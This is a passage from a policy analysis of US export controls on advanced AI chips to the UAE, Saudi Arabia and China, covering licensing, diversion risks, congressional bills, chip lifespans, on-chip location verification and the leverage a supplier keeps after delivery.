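| Investment | Matching data centres in the United States, within a wider Emirati pledge of $1.4 trillion | Public statements | The two governments' working group |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 become American companies | The July 2026 rule, without a definition | BIS |

The security and reporting promises were conditions of particular licences. Approved buyers no longer need a licence, so BIS cannot use one to set such conditions on new shipments. However, BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the authorities there. It expects the rule to result in about 50 fewer licence applications a year, each of which would have given officials a chance to ask questions.

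General prohibitions still apply to everyone on the list. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is. They may also need one if they know the buyer will use the chips to train an AI model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

The harder case is a Chinese company that rents computing time in an Emirati data centre without taking possession of a chip. Just Security says that the earlier licences limited this remote access, but that those limits ended when the licences did. G42 may keep its restrictions anyway, since it needs BIS's approval again in April 2027. Morgan Lewis expects the controls that Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what the US government asks of others.

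#### What allows the United States to stop supply

American export regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke licences and licence exceptions without notice and without finding that the buyer broke a promise. The UAE's nuclear agreement, by comparison, lets the United States leave early only after a serious breach.

BIS issued the July rule without inviting public comment, because the law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to do so. A later administration could use the same exemption to restore the UAE's earlier status. American officials have called their commitment to supply chips "ironclad", but the UAE has no known legal remedy if they abandon it. In the compliance rule, this raises r, the risk of losing supply despite complying.

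Some Gulf investors appear to be spreading their risks. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Just Security interprets both investments as a sign that the investors want to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems, though ordinary commercial motives could also explain them.

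### Reversals on sales to China

American policy on selling chips to China has changed at least as often. These changes matter to the Gulf because the Gulf conditions are mainly meant to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue.

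Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 percent going to the United States. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) noted that it was unclear what his national security conditions would be. BIS set out some in January. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), an exporter had to show that:

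- the sale would not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer had procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.

Only the second condition concerns how the buyer behaves, and it relies on the buyer to screen its own customers.

Export licences are normally confidential, so the public learned how BIS had applied the policy only when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release the records on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies,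 FT reports* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868 and lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD among the intended buyers. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that U.S. records covering December 2025 to May 2026 mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". By July some H200s had begun to reach China, according to Legis1's account of a hearing with Kessler.

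In six months, BIS approved more than twelve times as many chips for China as it had approved for G42 and Humain together. The comparison exaggerates the difference in computing power, because the Gulf companies' Blackwell chips are a newer generation and remain off limits to China. But the approvals for China weaken the case for some of the Gulf conditions. In 2025 Alibaba's cloud business in the UAE was a reason for American caution, and within about a year BIS had approved direct sales to Alibaba. Rules against diverting H200s from Abu Dhabi to China protect less when Nvidia can get a licence to ship them to China directly.

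The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out the disagreement over chip sales to China. Supporters hope the sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, while opponents fear they will fill gaps in China's own supply as it continues to pursue self-reliance. Supporters of the Gulf deals make a similar argument about dependence, but it is stronger for the Gulf because neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is close to making its own advanced chips.

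### Diversion, refusals and revocations

Smuggling of AI chips to China is well documented, but the proven cases do not involve Gulf governments or their main AI companies. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

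The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reported in late November that Washington was about to add the company to its trade blacklist because of its ties to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia. The company's controlling shareholder is allegedly a Chinese spy, but no court has ruled on the allegation. Blacklisting would not itself prove that Megaspeed diverted chips. Mast's committee also says that some of Nvidia's proposed sales to China relied on companies that could be fronts for smuggling.

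Few people are looking for diversion. At the July hearing, Kessler defended a request for $215 million more for BIS and called his enforcement unit overburdened. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published that month raised concerns about staffing, enforcement and the pace of regulation at the agency. The lack of a proven case against G42 or Humain is therefore only modest evidence that they have kept their promises. The anonymous source who described smuggling out of the UAE in 2025 did not publicly name the companies involved.

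There is no public record of a chip licence for a major Gulf company being refused or revoked. But licences are confidential, and a government can refuse by not answering. G42 waited six months between the agreement of May 2025 and the first approval, which had much the same effect as a temporary refusal. The licence requirement for H20 sales to China in April 2025 came closest to a sudden cut-off in these three years, and it lasted about three months.

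### What Congress may add

Several members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the executive. The main proposal is Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which his committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). It would require the administration to notify Congress before exporting certain chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) compares the procedure to congressional review of arms sales and adds that the bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

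If past arms sales are a guide, the two-year ban would matter more than the review, because a President can veto Congress's objection to a sale.

The same committee approved more export control bills in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed versions of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November lawmakers tried to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defence bill. In early December all three chip bills were still proposals.

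These bills are mostly about China, but they could affect the Gulf indirectly. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after revelations about his relationship with Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, and that this gave lawmakers new arguments for stricter controls. Gulf governments worry that Washington will become slower to approve chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the deals are safe because they rest on agreements between governments.

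Saudi Arabia has more to lose from a slowdown than the UAE because Humain still needs licences. In October 2026 the company announced plans with Nvidia to install about 27,000 processors, starting before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

### Do chip deals keep partners aligned?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that supplying chips gives the United States influence, because a country that builds its AI industry on American chips will adopt American security rules, invest in the United States and be more hesitant to move closer to China. They add that Huawei will sell to these countries if the United States refuses. Soliman expected the UAE to keep trading with China while following American standards for computing, cloud services and chips. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, says the July rule will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary about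 it inaccurate, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

G42's removal of Chinese equipment and its later work on data centre controls are the best evidence for this view. Both followed American demands and cost the company money. G42 took both steps while it was still waiting for most of its chips, so they support the case for making access conditional.

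The UAE's support in the war is weaker evidence because Iran attacked the UAE itself, which gave Abu Dhabi its own reasons to side with Washington. Chips also did not prevent Saudi Arabia from signing a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan nine months after Humain's approval.

Critics say each round of bargaining leaves fewer conditions. According to Just Security, the UAE obtained the July rule without making new security commitments or visible concessions on its relations with China and Russia. Israel, Saudi Arabia and other states will now ask for the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis also expects the rule to serve as a template. A country with large data centres could in time influence American AI policy, as well as being subject to American influence.

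The dates only partly support the critics. Conditions became stricter between October 2023 and January 2025, when Washington added a licence requirement, pressed G42 to cut its Chinese ties and planned limits on the middle tier. They have loosened at every major step since the change of government in Washington, so the pattern may reflect one administration's preferences more than a general tendency for such conditions to erode. Only a later administration's policy can show which explanation is right, and Just Security itself thinks the July rule may be vulnerable if Washington's leadership changes.

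The war has added an objection that has little to do with trust, because a recipient can keep every promise about security and diversion and still lose the chips to a missile. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, more than four months later.

The next fixed date is 6 April 2027, when the approval for G42 and Core42 expires unless they have become "U.S. companies" or BIS extends it. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but BIS has not said how much American ownership or control would be enough to qualify.

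## What a supplier can still withhold after the chips are delivered

If BIS lets G42's approval lapse next April, G42 will need a licence for new chips, but the ones already in Abu Dhabi will keep running. Washington's remaining leverage over the company would then depend on how much a delivered chip needs from the country that sold it. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, and a fighter aircraft needs a steady supply of parts. An AI chip mainly needs electricity and cooling, which the Gulf states can provide.

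### Old chips keep working

Chips wear out slowly. TrendForce, a market research company, reported an estimate that about 9 percent of heavily used AI chips fail each year, but the true rate is probably lower. The estimate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, during which faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. It counts every interruption as a dead chip, although engineers can clear many faults by restarting a machine.

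Companies that run large numbers of chips say the chips last a long time. Google says it has eight-year-old chips of its own design in full use, according to Goedecke's personal blog. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server containing Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020.

Owners tend to replace chips because newer ones are better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, studied five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 (2017). It measured the time from each chip's release to its last known use in training one of the ten largest AI models at the time. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

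*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), explains how a working chip can become worthless. Many data centres have limited power, so once new chips earn several times as much per kilowatt, the old ones are not worth running. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain.

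A country cut off from new chips could not replace its Blackwells with Rubins, so it would have good reason to run them until they failed, especially if its electricity was cheap. The chips would probably last well but fall behind newer ones within a few years, whereas Iran's F-14s declined slowly for lack of parts.

### What a cut-off country loses

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, and one country has 4 of them when its supplier stops selling to it. The world's stock then doubles every year while the country's stays the same. Suppose also that better software lets every chip, including the country's, do 50 percent more useful work each year.

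| Years since the cut-off | World's stock | Country's stock | Country's share | Useful work from the country's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 6 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 9 |
| 3 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 13.5 |

After three years, the same chips do more than three times as much work, but the country's share has fallen to one-eighth of what it was. A health ministry that uses a finished model to read scans would be better off each year, but a company that hoped to train models as good as the world's best would no longer be able to compete.

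Yearly doubling is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total soon grows at about the same rate. A *New York Times* report from July 2026, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the world's stock at about 20 million AI chips and projected that it would double roughly every nine months. At that speed, the country's share would fall to one-sixteenth in three years, or to about one-twentieth if 9 percent of its chips also failed each year.

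Measuring only raw computing power may also understate the loss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew by a factor of 4.6. The second figure includes the effects of memory and the links between chips, which have improved faster. A country that added no capacity that year would have kept 38 percent of its former share of computing power, but only 22 percent of its share of the capacity to run agents.

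This growth largely protects a chip supplier from the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants to keep its 4 percent share for another year needs 4 more units, as many as it has acquired in its whole history. It will need more deliveries for as long as it wants to keep up.

The penalty builds up slowly, which is a drawback for the supplier. In a seven-month chip cut-off, about as long as the suspension of new arms orders from Indonesia, the country cut off would lose about a third of its share. That may not deter a government at war, which cares more about the next few weeks than about its position in three years.

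Much of the loss can also be reversed quickly. When the stock of chips doubles every year, half of it is always less than a year old. If the supplier resumed sales after three years and the country bought 4 percent of the next year's new chips, its share of the stock would rise from 0.5 to 2.25 percent, more than half of what it had before the cut-off. A country that expects sales to resume therefore has less to fear from a cut-off than the table suggests.

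### What the supplier controls and what it cannot take back

A supplier can withhold four things, including replacement chips and software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own set of tools. A customer that was cut off would keep its installed version but could lose later fixes and support for new kinds of model. That would reduce the yearly gain from software in the example, though not to zero, since anyone can read published research and download openly released models.

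Withholding repairs gives a supplier less leverage over chips than over the machines that make them, which need regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, to get American permission to service restricted tools in China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Operators usually replace a failed AI chip instead of repairing it, so the supplier's leverage comes from withholding spare chips, which a customer can stockpile.

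The third lever is the operator of the data centre. Washington could order any of the American companies on the UAE's approved list to stop serving an Emirati customer, but it has no such control over chips that Core42 owns and runs itself. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, took account of this difference. It would have let an American company meet the bill's requirements by certifying that it kept continuous and secure control of its chips abroad (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025).

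The fourth thing a supplier can withhold is a customer's account for using computing power or AI models on someone else's machines. The developers of the leading American models mostly keep them on their own servers or those of their cloud partners. A ministry in Riyadh that relies on one of these models could lose access to it within minutes, however many chips Humain owned.

A supplier cannot take back the models a buyer already holds or the expertise its engineers have gained. Training a model produces its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can run on suitable chips. Jais, an Arabic language model that a G42 company released in 2023, was trained on a supercomputer in California. G42 published the weights, so no American decision could now take the model away from it. The UAE would also keep the engineers who have learned to run large data centres, much as Iran kept the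 people it had trained to build centrifuges.

### Checks built into chips, and proposals to go further

A supplier would have much more power if it could switch off a chip it had already delivered. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its AI chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It does offer Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers install on their own servers. The software sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to a service Nvidia runs.

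Nvidia describes the software as read-only, meaning that it cannot change a machine's settings. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The monitoring resembles the Pentagon's yearly count of missiles by serial number, except that it is continuous. Like that count, it does not show what the customer is using the equipment for, although it does show how hard the chips are working.

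Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate which country a chip is in. The Decoder reports that it measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, rather than using satellite positioning. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, told Reuters that such checks would give a general, country-level location, which is far more than BIS has now.

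Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for American government audits, was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt it. Core42 and Humain both rent out computing, so the requirement may cover them. The condition is Nvidia's rather than a government's, and Nvidia could drop it as easily as it imposed it.

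Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed and that they expected to release the text within days.

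The Chip Security Act would apply to chips after delivery. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips sent abroad to be covered by a security mechanism that could show whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose location checks, audits at the customer's site or another method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The objection is fair, since even the limited Saudi nuclear arrangement gives inspectors access with 24 hours' notice.

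CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft of the bill it examined prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, to a later study.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The requirement would make a chip more like a reactor, which stops when its owner cannot get fuel.

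| Feature | Status in early December 2026 | What it could tell the supplier | Could it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Available; Nvidia will require it of neoclouds abroad | Number, condition and workload of chips | No |
| Location estimate from signal delay | Developed by Nvidia as optional software | Roughly which country a chip is in | No |
| Legal duty to check location or hold audits | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | Whether someone has diverted a chip | No |
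| Licence to operate a chip | Foster plans a bill for 2027 | Whether the user has permission | Yes |
| Hardware kill switch | Nvidia says its chips have none | Nothing | Yes |

Newsroom America also reports a dispute over whether the tracking requirements are technically feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds suggests that at least the simpler checks are practical.

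### Renting computing power or owning it

A Gulf state can get computing power by renting it abroad, by hosting a foreign company's data centre or by owning the chips. Each choice gives the supplier a different amount of control.

| | Rented from a data centre in the United States | From an American company's data centre in the Gulf | From chips that a Gulf company owns and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
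| Effect of a cut-off | Immediate | Immediate, unless the host seizes the site | Gradual, as the chips fall behind |
| What the recipient keeps | Models and data it has already copied | The same, and perhaps the hardware | Chips, models and staff |
| Who can see how it uses the chips | The provider, to some extent | The provider, to some extent | Mainly the recipient |
| Recipient's main worry | An unjustified cut-off | An unjustified cut-off | Access to the next generation |

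Under the compliance rule, renting increases the recipient's loss from punishment (S) and makes that loss come sooner. It also makes detection (p) more likely, since the provider knows who its customers are and how much they use. Renting is therefore the safest way for a supplier to share computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10 percent in China, so most of the world would have to rent American computing power to use it.

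The same features make renting unattractive to a government that doubts its supplier. A new president can cut off all of a renter's access overnight, even if the renter has kept its promises. This gives Gulf states a good reason to want chips on their own soil, whether or not they intend to misuse them.

Even if an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the host controls the land, the electricity and the police. A host can use that control to keep foreign property, as Russia did in March 2022. After sanctions forced Western leasing companies to cancel their contracts with Russian airlines, Russia passed a law that allowed the airlines to re-register the aircraft and keep flying them. The owners lost control of more than 400 aircraft. They could still withhold parts and technical support, which made the fleet harder to maintain but did not ground it.

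A state that seized a data centre would get the buildings and the hardware but not the provider's engineers, future software or other services. The seizure would also frighten off other foreign investors.

The UAE has more to lose than most, because its promised investment in American data centres would give it valuable assets that the US could freeze. If G42 became an American-owned company, its new owners would have to obey American export law, but its chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

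### Do visible controls drive buyers away?

Critics say built-in controls would defeat their own purpose. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* sets out the argument that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy elsewhere, so the United States would lose both the sale and the tracking. Nvidia has also written that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, because a hostile state might learn to use it. The company also has a commercial reason to oppose anything that puts off customers.

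There is some sign of the reaction that critics expect. In 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly asked Nvidia to explain its location software, out of concern that it could be used for monitoring (Evertiq, 2025). But China is a poor guide to how other buyers will react, since it is the main target of the controls and has its own chip industry to promote. G42, by contrast, has discussed with its American partners how to give them a clearer view of its data centres.

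Supporters of location checks reply that checks make more sales possible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that without checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which increase demand for Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which allow smuggling. This argument is convincing up to a point, since a buyer that keeps its promises loses little if its supplier can confirm where its chips are.

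An off switch is different because it exposes an honest buyer to the supplier's changes of mind. Suppose American chips are worth 30 to a buyer and Chinese chips 10, and the supplier could use an off switch to take away all the value of the American chips. If r is the chance that it does so without good reason, the American chips are worth 30 × (1 − r), and the buyer should still choose them unless r is above two-thirds. If Chinese chips improved until they were worth 20, the buyer would switch once r passed one-third. How much control buyers will tolerate therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives are.

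### How good the alternatives are in 2026

Buyers have few alternatives outside American control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five major vendors of AI chips. Four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. On paper, Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at the low-precision arithmetic often used to run models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

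Huawei would therefore struggle to replace Nvidia in the Gulf. Matching the 70,000 Blackwell chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain would take about 470,000 Ascend 950s, nearly a third of Huawei's production for the year, and Chinese companies want those chips too. The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has relied on stocks of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

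Weak software also makes Chinese chips harder to use. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the tools for them as unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they could get them. But it thought developers could train models on Chinese chips at extra cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, but it would be enough for many national purposes.

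Huawei is closer to Nvidia on some measures. It links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip. If an Ascend costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs. The American threat is therefore stronger against a state that wants to train leading models than against one that would settle for running good models at home. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to train leading models, which gives Washington more influence over them than their existing stock of chips would suggest.

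American sales to China could erode this advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. China could then build data centres abroad that compete with American ones, and a Gulf state that had lost its American supply might rent American chips from a Chinese company. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. The latest version of the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block future licences for such sales, but it shortens the proposed ban on Blackwell sales to China from two years to 18 months.
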